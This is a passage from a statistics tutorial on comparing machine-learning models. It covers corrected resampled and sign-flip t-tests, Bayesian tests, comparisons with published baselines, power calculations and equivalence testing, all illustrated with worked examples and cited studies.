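| DenseNet121, WideResNet101 | 400 | 3.6 | 100% | 10% |
| DenseNet121, WideResNet101 | 640 | 4.0 | 100% | 32% |
| MobileNetV2, DenseNet121 | 400 | 0.3 | 70% | 0% |

Each test part was a quarter the size of the training part, so the correction was larger than in the invented case. With 20 splits, a lead had to exceed 1.15 times the standard deviation of the differences to be significant. Scores from small test parts vary so much that even a lead of several points was rarely significant.

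The table suggests that the correction was too strong for these networks, although some of this caution is appropriate because a small dataset may favour the wrong model however often the researcher splits it. If a test finds a difference in only 10% of study sets, the true lead should be about 0.8 standard errors. If that standard error were accurate, the averages would have been in the wrong order in about one study set in five. But at 400 training images, the averages for DenseNet121 and WideResNet101 were in the right order in all 50 study sets. A likely explanation is that the networks are unstable, which makes their scores less correlated across splits than Nadeau and Bengio assumed.

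Eve and colleagues checked the false positive rate by comparing each network with itself on two groups of splits from the same study set. The corrected test found a false difference in at most 8% of runs with two splits per group and at most 6% with three to ten, and the averages over networks and training sizes were below 3%. This check is easier than a real comparison. A study set can't favour a network over itself, so the differences have a true mean of zero on every study set and are independent once the study set is fixed. The ordinary paired t-test should therefore have passed too. The fifteenth comparison is more relevant because it was between two different networks whose true accuracies were nearly equal. The corrected test was significant there in at most one of the 50 study sets at each number of splits they tabulated. This is reassuring, but it covers only one pair of networks.

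More splits can therefore help a researcher choose the better model even when they don't help her show that it is better. In a simulation with ensembles of 2, 20 and 200 decision trees, where the largest is known to be the best, Eve and colleagues measured how much data it took to rank all three correctly 95% of the time. With ten splits, this took about one-eleventh as much data as with a single split, and with 100 splits about one-ninetieth. Someone who only has to pick a model can use the higher average from many splits, but claiming an improvement in a paper requires stronger evidence.

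### Sign-flip tests

The *sign-flip test* does not require the differences to be normally distributed. R. A. Fisher first proposed it, and *Multiple testing* (2026) explains it with data on the heights of paired maize plants. If two models are equally good, a 5-point lead for A was just as likely to be a 5-point lead for B. The test therefore computes the mean difference for every combination of plus and minus signs on the observed differences. The p-value is the share of these means that are at least as extreme as the observed one.

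K differences have 2^K possible combinations of signs. At best, only the observed combination and the one with every sign reversed are as extreme as the data, so the two-tailed p-value cannot be lower than 2/2^K. For five pairs, the minimum is 2/32 = 0.0625. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) gives the general rule, by which a two-tailed test at the 5% level needs at least six pairs.

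In the invented example, the tie on split 2 makes the p-value even larger, because changing the sign of a zero difference has no effect. Two of the 32 sign combinations have a mean of 2.4 or more, so the p-value is 0.0625 one-tailed and 0.125 two-tailed.

The problem is worse with three runs. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives an example with three paired seeds, where the differences are 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. All three have the same sign, but the p-value is 0.125 for a one-tailed test and 0.25 for a two-tailed test, the lowest possible with three pairs.

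Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, trained image and text classifiers with three shared seeds, and declared an improvement only if the sign-flip p-value was below 0.05 and the bootstrap interval was above zero. No comparison met this standard, including one where Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.003. With three pairs, the exact two-tailed sign-flip p-value can't be lower than 0.25, so the protocol would have rejected even an improvement of 20 points. Du presents the protocol as a guard against overclaiming and expects reasonable power from five or more seeds, but with exactly five the p-value still can't fall below 0.05.

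Adding random splits solves this problem, but overlapping splits usually produce positively correlated differences, which violate an assumption of the sign-flip test. The test requires that changing the sign of any one difference leaves the joint distribution of all the differences unchanged. If two differences are positively correlated, changing the sign of one makes their correlation negative. The sign-flip test therefore suits paired seeds on a fixed test set, if there are at least six pairs. On overlapping random splits, it has the same flaw as the ordinary paired t-test.

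### The Bayesian correlated t-test

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that A is better, which a p-value does not. It requires a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each difference was before the experiment. Combining the prior with the data gives the *posterior*, which describes how plausible each difference is afterwards.

Benavoli and colleagues proposed a Bayesian t-test in 2017 that accounts for correlation between splits. With the usual non-informative prior, which favours no particular difference, the posterior is a t distribution centred on the observed mean difference, with the corrected standard error as its scale. In the invented case, the centre is 2.4 points, the scale is 1.16 points and there are four degrees of freedom.

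The researcher also chooses a *zone of practical equivalence*, the range of differences too small to matter. If she sets it at ±1 point, the posterior gives three probabilities:

- A is better by more than a point: 0.85.
- The difference is within a point either way: 0.13.
- B is better by more than a point: 0.02.

Williams recommends drawing a conclusion only when one of these probabilities reaches a threshold such as 0.95. By that rule, the experiment is undecided.

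The probability that A is better by any amount is 0.947, which is one minus the corrected one-tailed p-value of 0.053. With this prior, the Bayesian test therefore uses the same evidence and assumed correlation as the corrected t-test. It also gives the probability that the difference is large enough to matter, which Williams considers more useful than a p-value.

That answer depends on the zone. Williams notes that a gain of one point removes a fifth of the errors of a classifier that is 95% accurate, but matters much less at 75%. When the scale has no obvious meaning, a common default is a tenth of the standard deviation of the differences. Here that would be only ±0.2 points, and the probability that A is better by more than this is about 0.94. This default is a poor choice for scores from random splits, because the standard deviation depends on the size of the test parts and has little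 to do with what matters in practice.

The figure of 0.85 also depends on the non-informative prior, under which a lead of 30 points is as plausible as a lead of one. If most new models improve on their baselines by very little, 0.85 is too high.

The test can also show that two models are practically equivalent, but 1,000 examples are too few for that here. Even if the mean difference were zero and the standard deviation unchanged, only 56% of the posterior would lie within a point of zero. With unlimited splits of the same data, that share would reach only about 85%.

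### The higher mean or the larger share of wins

All the t-tests above compare mean scores. Sometimes one model has the higher mean while the other wins on most splits.

This happened in the Yelp experiment by Eve and colleagues, described earlier, where XLM-RoBERTa occasionally failed to learn. With 3,000 training examples, BERT's mean accuracy was 0.56 points higher, a significant difference over 50 study sets (p = 0.037). Yet XLM-RoBERTa scored higher in roughly 70% to 85% of single-split comparisons, even with larger test sets.

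Which model is better depends on how people will use it. Someone who can recognise a failed run and train again may prefer XLM-RoBERTa. If a system retrains with nobody checking the runs, the mean is more relevant because it includes the failures. A researcher should choose between comparing means and counting wins before seeing the scores, because the two methods can support opposite claims.

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that A outperforms B as the proportion of paired runs in which A scores higher, with a bootstrap confidence interval. They declare A better if the interval's lower end is above 0.5, which makes the result significant, and its upper end is above 0.75, their threshold for a meaningful advantage.

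In simulations with 50 runs per model, this rule had about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of meaningful differences. Declaring a winner from a single run gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75%. The third rule required the difference between the averages to exceed a fixed threshold, which they set to match typical published improvements. It had under 5% false positives but missed about 90%, largely because the threshold was fixed. They note that a t-test avoids this problem by adapting its threshold to the variance and the number of runs. The results are therefore a good reason to avoid fixed thresholds, but a much weaker reason to avoid t-tests.

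The rule also works badly with few splits, because the result can depend on how one tie is counted. In the invented case, A won four splits and tied one. If the tie counts as a failure to win, the share is 0.8 and the bootstrap interval runs from 0.4 to 1.0, so the result is not significant. If the tie counts as half a win, the share is 0.9, the interval runs from 0.7 to 1.0, and A passes both conditions. If A had won all five, the interval would have zero width, because every bootstrap sample would contain only wins. The bootstrap also treats overlapping splits as independent.

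Another problem with the 0.75 threshold is that the lead it requires depends on the size of the test set. If the differences are normally distributed, a model that wins 75% of the time has a mean lead of 0.67 standard deviations, or 1.4 points in the invented example. A larger test set would reduce the standard deviation, so a smaller lead would count as meaningful. The share of wins is still worth reporting next to the mean, because a disagreement between them is a sign that one model sometimes fails.

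### Choosing a test

The corrected resampled t-test is the best default for comparing two models on the same random splits of one small dataset. The other tests are for other designs or slightly different questions.

| Test | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paired t-test | Paired runs whose differences are independent | On overlapping splits, false positives increase with every split |
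| Corrected resampled t-test | Repeated random splits, both models on each | Assumes a correlation; can have very little power on small datasets |
| McNemar's test | One split, one run of each model | Ignores variation between training sets and seeds |
| 5×2 cross-validation test | Five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation | Trains on half the data; the numerator is a single difference |
| K-fold test of Bayle and colleagues | K-fold cross-validation with saved answers | Too many false positives if the procedures are unstable |
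| t-test on sorted averages | Repeated K-fold cross-validation | Its justification is only empirical |
| Sign-flip test | At least six paired runs on a fixed test set | Cannot reach a two-tailed 0.05 with fewer pairs; unsuitable for overlapping splits |
| Bayesian correlated t-test | Repeated random splits, both models on each | Assumes the same correlation; depends on the prior and the chosen zone |
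| Probability of outperforming | Many paired runs | Ignores the size of wins and losses; unreliable with few runs |

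## Comparing with a single published figure

Researchers often copy a baseline's published score instead of running the baseline themselves. Suppose the paper that introduced baseline B reports a single accuracy, 79.0%, and the researcher copies it into her results table beside model A's 83.0%. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight language models and found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Only eight reran the other models under a single evaluation set-up.

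### Testing against a constant

The usual test for this situation is the one-sample t-test, which compares the mean of a set of scores with a fixed number c:

t = (mean of A − c) / (s / √n).

A's mean is 4.0 points above 79.0, and its ordinary standard error is 3.87/√5 = 1.73 points, so t is 2.31. With four degrees of freedom, the one-tailed p-value is 0.041. The SciPy call `ttest_1samp(A, 79.0, alternative="greater")` runs this test.

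With the Nadeau–Bengio correction for overlapping splits, the standard error rises to 2.16 points, t falls to 1.85 and the p-value rises to 0.069.

Both versions test whether A's average accuracy exceeds the constant 79.0. They do not test whether A beats the baseline method, B, because they treat B's published accuracy as exact. Testing against a constant makes sense in an example from the manual of Past, a statistics program, which compares oxygen isotope values from several sea shells with the average composition of seawater. A machine-learning researcher might similarly compare a model's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common class, or with a minimum that a customer has set. But a published accuracy is a measurement, and another run of the same method would probably have given a different figure.

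In the invented example, the researcher also ran B herself, and it averaged 80.6%. A leads that average by 2.4 points and the published figure by 4.0.

### Allowing for noise in the published figure

Suppose that 79.0 came from a single run and that B's scores vary as much from run to run as A's do. The difference between A's mean and the published score then has two sources of noise. A's mean contributes a variance of s²/n and the published run contributes s², so the standard error is

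s × √(1 + 1/n).

For A this is 3.87 × √1.2 = 4.24 points. The lead is still 4.0 points, but t falls to 0.94 and the one-tailed p-value rises to 0.20. This calculation ignores the overlap between A's splits. If the published run used separate data, allowing for the overlap would raise the p-value only to about 0.22, because most of the uncertainty now comes from the published run.

| How the test treats 79.0 | Standard error | t | One-tailed p | Lead needed for p = 0.05 |
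|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, ordinary test | 1.73 | 2.31 | 0.041 | 3.7 points |
| Constant, corrected for overlap | 2.16 | 1.85 | 0.069 | 4.6 points |
| One run with A's variance | 4.24 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 9.0 points |

The last row is the Crawford–Howell test, which neuropsychologists use to compare one patient with a small group of healthy people. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, trace the test to a 1981 biology textbook by Sokal and Rohlf and credit Crawford and Howell with popularising it in 1998. Here the published run takes the patient's place and A's five runs are the healthy group. The null hypothesis is that the published score comes from the same population as A's scores. The one-sample test instead treats the published score as a constant with zero variance, as the CBU statistics Wiki's *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls* explains.

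Neuropsychologists have made the same mistake as machine-learning researchers. *Single case research in neuropsychology* (Crawford and Garthwaite, 2012) examined five methods for comparing one case with a group. Three were equivalent and had grossly inflated false positive rates, while the Crawford–Howell test kept to its intended rate. *A statistical method for single sample analysis of HumanMethylation450 array data* (Rezwan, Docherty and colleagues, 2015) compared individual patients with 50 controls using real genetic data, and the one-sample test gave many more false positives than the Crawford–Howell test.

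Running A more often makes the problem worse. If the two methods are equally good, their scores are normally distributed with the same variance, and all runs are independent, the one-sample test at the one-tailed 5% level finds a false improvement in 22% of experiments with five runs of A. The rate rises to 36% with 20 runs and 43% with 100. A blog post, *crawford howell 1998 t test for case* (2012), explains why: extra observations give a better estimate of the group's mean, but they give no information about how far a single score may fall from it. With enough runs, the test will detect any chance deviation in the published score. The Crawford–Howell standard error cannot fall below s, so even with unlimited runs of A, a lead would need to exceed about 6.4 points to be significant.

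This comparison assumes that B's run was as noisy as one of A's, which we can partly check from the size of B's test set. If B's 79.0% came from 100 test examples, its binomial standard error is 4.1 points, close to A's standard deviation of 3.9. If it came from 10,000 examples, the binomial standard error is 0.4 points, and using A's variance would exaggerate the noise. The binomial standard error doesn't include variation between B's training runs, which can't be estimated from one score.

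### The MultiBERTs advice

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, faced this problem with BERT, which thousands of papers had studied using one released set of weights. They trained 25 new versions that differed only in their initial weights and the order of the training data. When a baseline has only one score, they recommend calculating a confidence interval around the new model's average and reporting where the baseline's score falls relative to it. They advise interpreting the result conservatively, because one score gives no information about the baseline's variance.

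Sellam and colleagues calculate the interval with the *Multi-Bootstrap*, which draws a set of training seeds with replacement from those available, draws a set of test examples in the same way, and averages the corresponding models' scores on those examples. Repeating this many times shows how much the average could vary. Drawing only seeds or only examples can lower the p-value. When they compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, the p-value was 0.13 when they drew both, 0.053 with only examples and 0.005 with only seeds.

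Like other bootstraps, the Multi-Bootstrap is unreliable with only five runs. In the invented case, the researcher can instead use the corrected t interval, which runs from 77.0% to 89.0%. The published 79.0% lies inside it, so the researcher would report that A's observed average is higher than the published figure but that the data are also compatible with a true average slightly below it.

One of Sellam and colleagues' own results shows why the conservative reading is needed. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering benchmark, their 25 new models scored higher on average than the original BERT, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 2.9 points for the difference and a p-value below 0.001. They took this as support for the hypothesis that their training procedure was better than the original one. But the calculation treats the original model as fixed, so the p-value applies only to that one set of weights.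 The original scored below all 25 new models. If all 26 had come from equally good procedures, the original would have had a 1 in 26 chance (about 4%) of coming last. That is some evidence that the procedures differ, but far weaker than a p-value below 0.001 would be.

### When the paper gives a mean and a standard deviation

Some papers report a mean, a standard deviation and the number of runs, which are the only figures Welch's t-test requires for each model. Suppose B's paper gives "79.0 ± 2.5, five runs" and the 2.5 is a standard deviation. B's variance divided by five is 1.25, and A's is 3.00. The standard error is √4.25 = 2.06 points, t is 1.94 with 6.8 degrees of freedom, and the one-tailed p-value is 0.047. The SciPy call is `ttest_ind_from_stats(83.0, 3.87, 5, 79.0, 2.5, 5, equal_var=False, alternative="greater")`.

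The function expects standard deviations, and it cannot detect a standard error entered by mistake. The result depends on what the author meant by ±:

| Meaning of ± 2.5 | B's standard deviation | Standard error of the difference | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.5 | 2.06 | 0.047 |
| Standard error | 5.6 | 3.04 | 0.11 |
| Half-width of a 95% t interval | 2.0 | 1.95 | 0.043 |

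The standard deviation is the standard error multiplied by √n. If the paper gives a 95% interval, dividing its half-width by the t multiplier, which is 2.78 for five runs, gives the standard error. If the paper does not say which of these it reports, the researcher should ask the authors or give the least favourable of the possible p-values. Some published standard deviations are slightly too small because NumPy's `std` function divides by n by default instead of n − 1. For A's five scores, it would return 3.46 instead of 3.87.

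A correctly labelled standard deviation may still describe the wrong kind of variation. The standard deviation across test images, for example, can be far larger than the one across training runs, and dividing it by the square root of the number of runs would not give a valid standard error. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical-imaging conference, in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* More than half reported no measure of uncertainty, and only five gave a standard deviation on an independent test set. The other standard deviations came from cross-validation folds, different training configurations or unclear methods.

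If B's five runs came from random splits with the same proportions as A's, the Nadeau–Bengio correction for overlapping splits multiplies the standard error by 1.25, and the p-value rises from 0.047 to 0.08. The correction is appropriate if the two papers used separate datasets. If both split the same 1,000 examples, some of the error from sampling those examples affects both means equally and cancels in their difference, so the correction is probably too large.

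Many papers omit even these summaries. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed research on SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of a rare class. Of 57 papers that used it as a baseline, 13 reported only plots, averages or ranks, so readers could not compare scores on individual datasets.

### Differences that no formula repairs

All these calculations assume that A and B were tested under the same conditions. If they weren't, the difference between their scores includes an error of unknown size, which more runs will not reduce.

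A different split may add only noise if both papers divided the data at random in the same proportions. But if the data was split by patient for B and by image for A, A's task was easier. The training sizes may also differ. If B was trained on 900 examples and A on 800, B had an advantage.

One test set can be harder than another, even when both come from the same source. Benchmarks change as their maintainers correct labels and remove bad examples, so two papers may use the same dataset name for different files.

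*Preprocessing* includes decisions about which examples to keep. If the researcher removed duplicates but B was trained and tested on data that still contained them, B's published score may include test examples that B saw in training. Higher-resolution images could also give either model an advantage unrelated to its design.

The new model often gets a larger *tuning budget* than the published baseline. Its inventor may try hundreds of settings on the dataset used for the comparison, while the baseline was tuned years ago, perhaps for another purpose. Rerunning the baseline with its old settings does not remove this difference.

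A *published best run* has the opposite effect. If B's published score is the highest of five runs with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, it would on average be 4.5 points above B's true mean. A published 79.0 would then suggest a true average nearer 74.5, and comparing 79.0 with A's average would be unfair to A.

Since these errors can favour either model, the researcher cannot assume that a comparison with a published figure is conservative. A paper may also copy its baseline scores from another paper. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* found that the paper on QC-SMOTE, a later variant of SMOTE, took its baseline scores from the paper on another variant. Unless authors say that they copied a score, readers cannot tell whether the models ran under identical conditions.

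Even a careful attempt to match an old set-up can fail. Sellam and colleagues followed the original BERT code, but the exact training data were no longer available, so they used a newer collection built in the same way. They also used longer text sequences for most of the training. After one million training steps, the number in the original paper, their models matched the original on SQuAD but scored lower on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. After two million steps, they matched it on GLUE and were significantly better on SQuAD. Comparing a new model with a retrained BERT could therefore lead to a different conclusion than comparing it with BERT's published scores, depending on the task and the number of steps.

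### How many published claims could be chance?

Christodoulou and colleagues estimated how often medical-imaging papers claim an improvement that chance could explain. More than 80% of the MICCAI papers claimed that their method outperformed others, but only 13% of those on classification and 10% of those on segmentation (marking the region of an image that contains, say, a tumour) used a significance test. The median lead over the second-best method was 0.01 for both tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

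For each paper with enough information, Christodoulou and colleagues calculated the *probability of a false claim*, which is the probability, given the published results, that the second-ranked method is at least as good as the first. For classification, the calculation uses the two accuracies, the number of test images, and the share of images that both methods classify correctly, which they call the *congruence*. Papers rarely report the congruence, so they estimated it by running five network architectures on 12 medical-imaging tasks and used the median, 0.67.

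Suppose A gets 83 of 100 test images right, B gets 79, and both are right on 67. Then only A is right on 16 images and only B on 12. Starting from a prior that favours neither method, we can draw many plausible pairs of true rates for these two outcomes and count how often B's rate is at least as high as A's. The resulting probability is 0.23. If both methods had been right on 78 images instead, only A would be right on 5 and only B on 1, and the probability would fall to 0.06. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so the published figures alone do not determine how strong the evidence is.

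For segmentation, they used the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions. The formula is essentially a paired t-test across images:

t = lead × √n / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2 r s_A s_B).

Here n is the number of test images, s is the standard deviation of a method's scores across images, and r is the correlation between the two methods' scores. Papers often omitted the standard deviations, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated them from the mean scores. They set r at 0.67, the median among 19 methods in an earlier segmentation competition.

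| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the calculation | 43 | 131 |
| Median test set, all papers with one | 500 images | 62 images |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% of papers | 53% of papers |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% of papers | 25% of papers |

Segmentation did better despite its smaller test sets because each image's score summarises many pixels, while a classified image is simply right or wrong.

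The 86% includes both papers with a 6% probability and papers with a 45% probability, so it is not the share of claims that are false. Probabilities above 30% are more worrying, because a slightly lucky test set could supply almost as much evidence as those methods have.

The assumed values are the main weakness. A new method that slightly modifies an old one will usually agree with it more often than two unrelated networks do, which would make the true probability lower. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with the upper and lower quartiles of the congruence and of the estimated standard deviations, and their conclusions held, but they still applied the same value to nearly every paper. The probabilities may also be too low, because the formulas account only for the choice of test images and not for variation between training runs, unequal tuning or the selection of a best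 run. The results cover only papers from one conference that had a separate test set and reported the necessary figures. For classification, that was about a third of the 126 papers.

They also calculated how large a test set must be for an observed lead of 0.01 to have less than a 5% probability of being false. For accuracy, it must have about 4,000 images, at least eight times the median size. For the Dice coefficient, it must have about 620, ten times the median.

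The number of images needed for classification is, by a normal approximation, about 27,000 times the share of images that exactly one of the two methods gets right. That is 2,700 images if the share is 10% and 8,100 if it is 30%. With only 100 test examples, as in the invented case, a published lead of one point is almost no evidence that one method is better.

*Claims Reloaded*, an online tool from the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), lets authors and reviewers run these calculations. It is most useful for judging a published table when nobody can rerun the models.

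### What to do, in order of preference

**Rerun the baseline on the same splits.** This removes most differences in set-up, provided that both models get the same tuning budget, and it allows a paired test. In the invented case, the corrected standard error of the difference is 1.16 points, against 4.24 for a comparison with one noisy published run. The paper should give the published figure as well:

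> We ran B's published code on the same five splits as A, with the same tuning budget. A's mean accuracy was 2.4 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 5.6; corrected resampled t-test, one-tailed p = 0.053). B averaged 80.6% in our runs, compared with the published figure of 79.0%.

The Crawford–Howell test can check whether the rerun is consistent with the published score. B's five scores have a mean of 80.6 and a standard deviation of 2.3, so the published score of 79.0 gives t = −0.63 and a two-tailed p-value of 0.56. The check is weak because the gap would have to exceed 7 points to be significant, but it can detect a badly flawed reproduction.

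**Obtain the baseline's per-example predictions.** If rerunning B is too expensive, its authors may still have its answers on an official test set. The researcher can then score A on the same examples and use McNemar's test, with no need to guess how often the models agree. With the 16 and 12 examples from the calculation above, she could write:

B's developers supplied its predictions on the 100 official test examples. A alone was right on 16 of them and B alone on 12 (McNemar's test, two-tailed p = 0.57). The test compares one trained model of each type and does not measure variation between training runs.

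She must also check that none of the official test examples were in A's training data.

**Use the published summaries.** A mean, a standard deviation and a number of runs allow for noise in the baseline, but not for differences in set-up:

> B's published mean accuracy is 79.0% (standard deviation 2.5 points, five random splits). A's mean was 4.0 points higher (Welch's t-test from summary statistics, corrected for overlapping splits, one-tailed p = 0.08). The two experiments used different splits and separate tuning.

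**Test against the constant only if nothing else is available.** The claim should then be about the published figure, and "A outperforms B" is too strong whatever the p-value:

> A's mean accuracy over five splits was 83.0% (95% confidence interval 77.0% to 89.0%). The only published result for B, 79.0% from a single run, lies within this interval. A one-sample test against 79.0%, corrected for overlapping splits, gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.069. We did not rerun B, and the test does not account for noise in B's score or for differences in data and tuning.

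## How many trials to run, and what a non-significant result means

The number of trials a comparison needs depends on the smallest true difference the researcher wants to detect, the spread of the scores, the significance threshold, and the desired power. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that one experiment in five will miss a true difference of the chosen size.

### Calculating the number of runs

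For two models whose runs are all independent, a normal approximation gives the number of runs per model:

n = 2s² × (z_threshold + z_power)² / d².

Here s² is the average variance of the two models' scores and d is the difference to detect. The first z is 1.645 for a one-tailed test at the 5% level and 1.96 for a two-tailed one. The second is 0.842 for 80% power and 1.282 for 90%. The formula follows from the standard error of the difference, √(2s²/n). For 80% power, the true difference must exceed the significance threshold by 0.842 standard errors, so that the observed difference falls below the threshold in only 20% of experiments.

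In the invented case, the average variance is (15 + 5.3)/2 = 10.15. To detect a true lead of 2.4 points with 80% power in a one-tailed test, the researcher needs 2 × 10.15 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 2.4² = 21.8, rounded up to 22 runs per model. With five runs per model, the test's power would be about 29%.

| True difference (points) | One-tailed, 80% power | Two-tailed, 80% power | One-tailed, 90% power |
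|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 160 | 174 |
| 2.4 | 22 | 28 | 31 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. The approximation treats the variance as known, so a t-test needs about one more run than the table shows.

The difference in the formula should be the smallest one that would matter in practice. Using the observed difference from a finished experiment gives no information beyond its p-value, because an observed difference exactly at the significance threshold always gives a power of about 50%.

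### Why extra splits are not extra runs

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but runs on overlapping splits are correlated. Power therefore levels off as she adds splits, as the corrected t statistic does. The table gives the power of the one-tailed corrected resampled t-test in the invented case, assuming normally distributed differences with a variance of 4.3 and a correlation of exactly 0.1.

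| True lead (points) | 5 splits | 20 splits | 100 splits | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 53% | 87% | 95% | 97% |
| 1 | 18% | 31% | 39% | 42% |

The 2.4-point lead is much easier to detect with paired runs than with independent ones. But the chance of detecting a one-point lead stays below 50% no matter how many splits are used. Even with unlimited splits, a lead must be at least about 1.7 points to be detected with 80% power.

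She needs more labelled examples to detect a one-point lead with 80% power. If the variance of the differences were inversely proportional to the size of the test set, she would need about 4,600 examples with 20 splits, or about 3,000 with unlimited splits.

Language-model evaluations have the same limit when researchers rerun a model on the same questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives the example of a 30-question mathematics benchmark that one public index runs ten times. Treating the repeats as 300 independent questions gives unreliable p-values, so the paper proposes averaging the repeats for each question first and then treating the questions as the sample.

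*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) measured the change in score across 27 lineages of a harness, the software that surrounds a language model. The changes had a standard deviation of 11.9 points, so the study could detect an average gain of about 6.4 to 6.7 points with 80% power. Detecting a gain of 3 points would take 126 independent lineages. Under one assumption about the noise in each measurement, unlimited repeats on the same 27 lineages would lower the detectable gain only to 5.9 points. Assuming more noise, they would lower it to 2.1 points. It is therefore worth estimating how much of the spread repeats can remove before running them.

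### The danger of a small pilot

Researchers usually estimate the spread from a pilot, a small first experiment. Colas and colleagues (2018) ran two variants of a reinforcement-learning algorithm five times each on a simulated running robot. The second variant earned 1,382 more points of reward, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and Welch's test gave a two-tailed p-value of 0.1. They calculated that the test had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size with five runs per variant and a 19% chance with ten. When they used ten runs per variant, the p-value was 0.0037.

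The pilot worked out well here, but five runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. Colas and colleagues considered a true difference of 0.9 standard deviations, which takes 17 runs per model to detect with 80% power. A pilot of five runs can easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, and the calculation then gives only seven runs per model, which would have a power of about 48%. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs and more final runs than the formula prescribes.

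The invented case has the same weakness. The average variance is based on ten scores and has only eight degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval for the true variance runs from about 4.6 to 37. The required number of runs per model could be anything from 10 to 80, and 22 is only a rough guide.

In 2019, Colas and colleagues simulated the power of Welch's two-tailed test directly. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, they found the following:

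| True difference (standard deviations) | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | 50 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 19% | 34% | 69% | 94% |
| 1 | 27% | 55% | 86% | – | – |
| 2 | 77% | 99% | – | – | – |

With five runs per model, a test has just under 80% power to detect even a difference of two standard deviations. The 2.4-point lead in the invented example is only about 0.75 standard deviations.

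### Run counts for language models

The same arithmetic applies to language-model agents, whose scores vary between runs even without retraining. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times per configuration on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not remove the variation.

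From that median they calculated how many runs each agent needs for 80% power:

| Improvement | p < 0.05 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | 53 | 77 |
| 2 points | 9 | 14 | 20 |
| 5 points | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The bottom row is too optimistic because two runs give almost no information about the spread. The calculation also applies only to performance on those 500 problems.

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, used a power analysis to show that the usual few runs are too few. With five runs per system, a test can detect a five-point difference with 90% power only if the standard deviation is at most about 2.1 points. They calculated that nine runs would be enough to show that a system with a standard deviation of 4 points exceeds this limit. They ran every configuration 30 times, and the median width of the 95% intervals fell from about 5 points with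 three runs to below 2 points with 30.

### "No significant difference" does not mean "equally good"

A test with low power will usually give a non-significant result, whether or not the models differ. In *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, Berrar (2024) compared two classifiers that were identical except that one received the correct answers to 2% of the test cases, which made it better by construction. In 1,000 repeats with new data, the corrected resampled t-test detected this advantage only 200 times. Each of the other 800 experiments could have led to a claim that the classifiers performed equally well.

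To support such a claim, a researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, much like the zone of practical equivalence in the Bayesian test. She then reverses the usual null hypothesis and assumes that the models differ by at least that margin. In the standard procedure, *two one-sided tests* (TOST), one test checks whether A's true lead is greater than minus the margin, and the other checks whether it is less than the margin. She can declare equivalence only if both are significant.

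Suppose she had chosen a margin of ±3 points in the invented example. The corrected standard error is 1.16 points, with four degrees of freedom.

1. For the lower end, t = (2.4 + 3)/1.16 = 4.7 and p = 0.005. She can rule out that A is worse by three points or more.
2. For the upper end, t = (3 − 2.4)/1.16 = 0.52 and p = 0.32. She cannot rule out that A is better by three points or more.

The larger p-value counts, so the result is 0.32 and she cannot declare equivalence.

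A confidence interval gives the same answer. The 90% interval, which matches one-tailed tests at the 5% level, is 2.4 ± 2.13 × 1.16, or −0.1 to 4.9 points. Equivalence within three points would require the whole interval to lie between −3 and 3, but it extends above 3. The interval also includes zero, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. The experiment was too small to determine whether the models differ or are equivalent within three points. Even if the two models had been exactly equal, five splits would have established equivalence within three points less than half the time.

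A difference can also be significant and too small to matter. Comparisons of accuracy by Knopov and Shvai, with a margin of ±1 point, include all four possible outcomes:

| Comparison | 90% interval (points) | Difference from zero? | Equivalent within ±1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, two learning rates, inference task (25 pairs) | 0.28 to 0.52 | Yes | Yes |
| BERT, two learning rates, sentiment task (25 pairs) | 0.67 to 1.01 | Yes | Not shown |
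| Small image network, two optimisers (10 pairs) | −0.80 to 0.77 | Not shown | Yes |
| BERT, shorter or longer pretraining, small inference task (5 pairs) | −1.3 to 9.4 | Not shown | Not shown |

In the second row, the interval crosses the margin by a hundredth of a point. An experimenter who chose the margin after seeing this result could set it to 1.1 points and claim equivalence, so she must choose it before the experiment. The right margin depends on the decision she has to make. If she is deciding whether to adopt a more complicated method, for example, it depends on how large a gain would justify the added complexity.

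### How many runs equivalence takes

Knopov and Shvai began with a failed attempt to show equivalence. One of them had compared two ways of training a type of image model, with two runs each, and found average AUCs of 0.702 and 0.708. To show equivalence, the 90% confidence interval for the difference had to lie within ±0.01, but it ran from −0.032 to 0.043.

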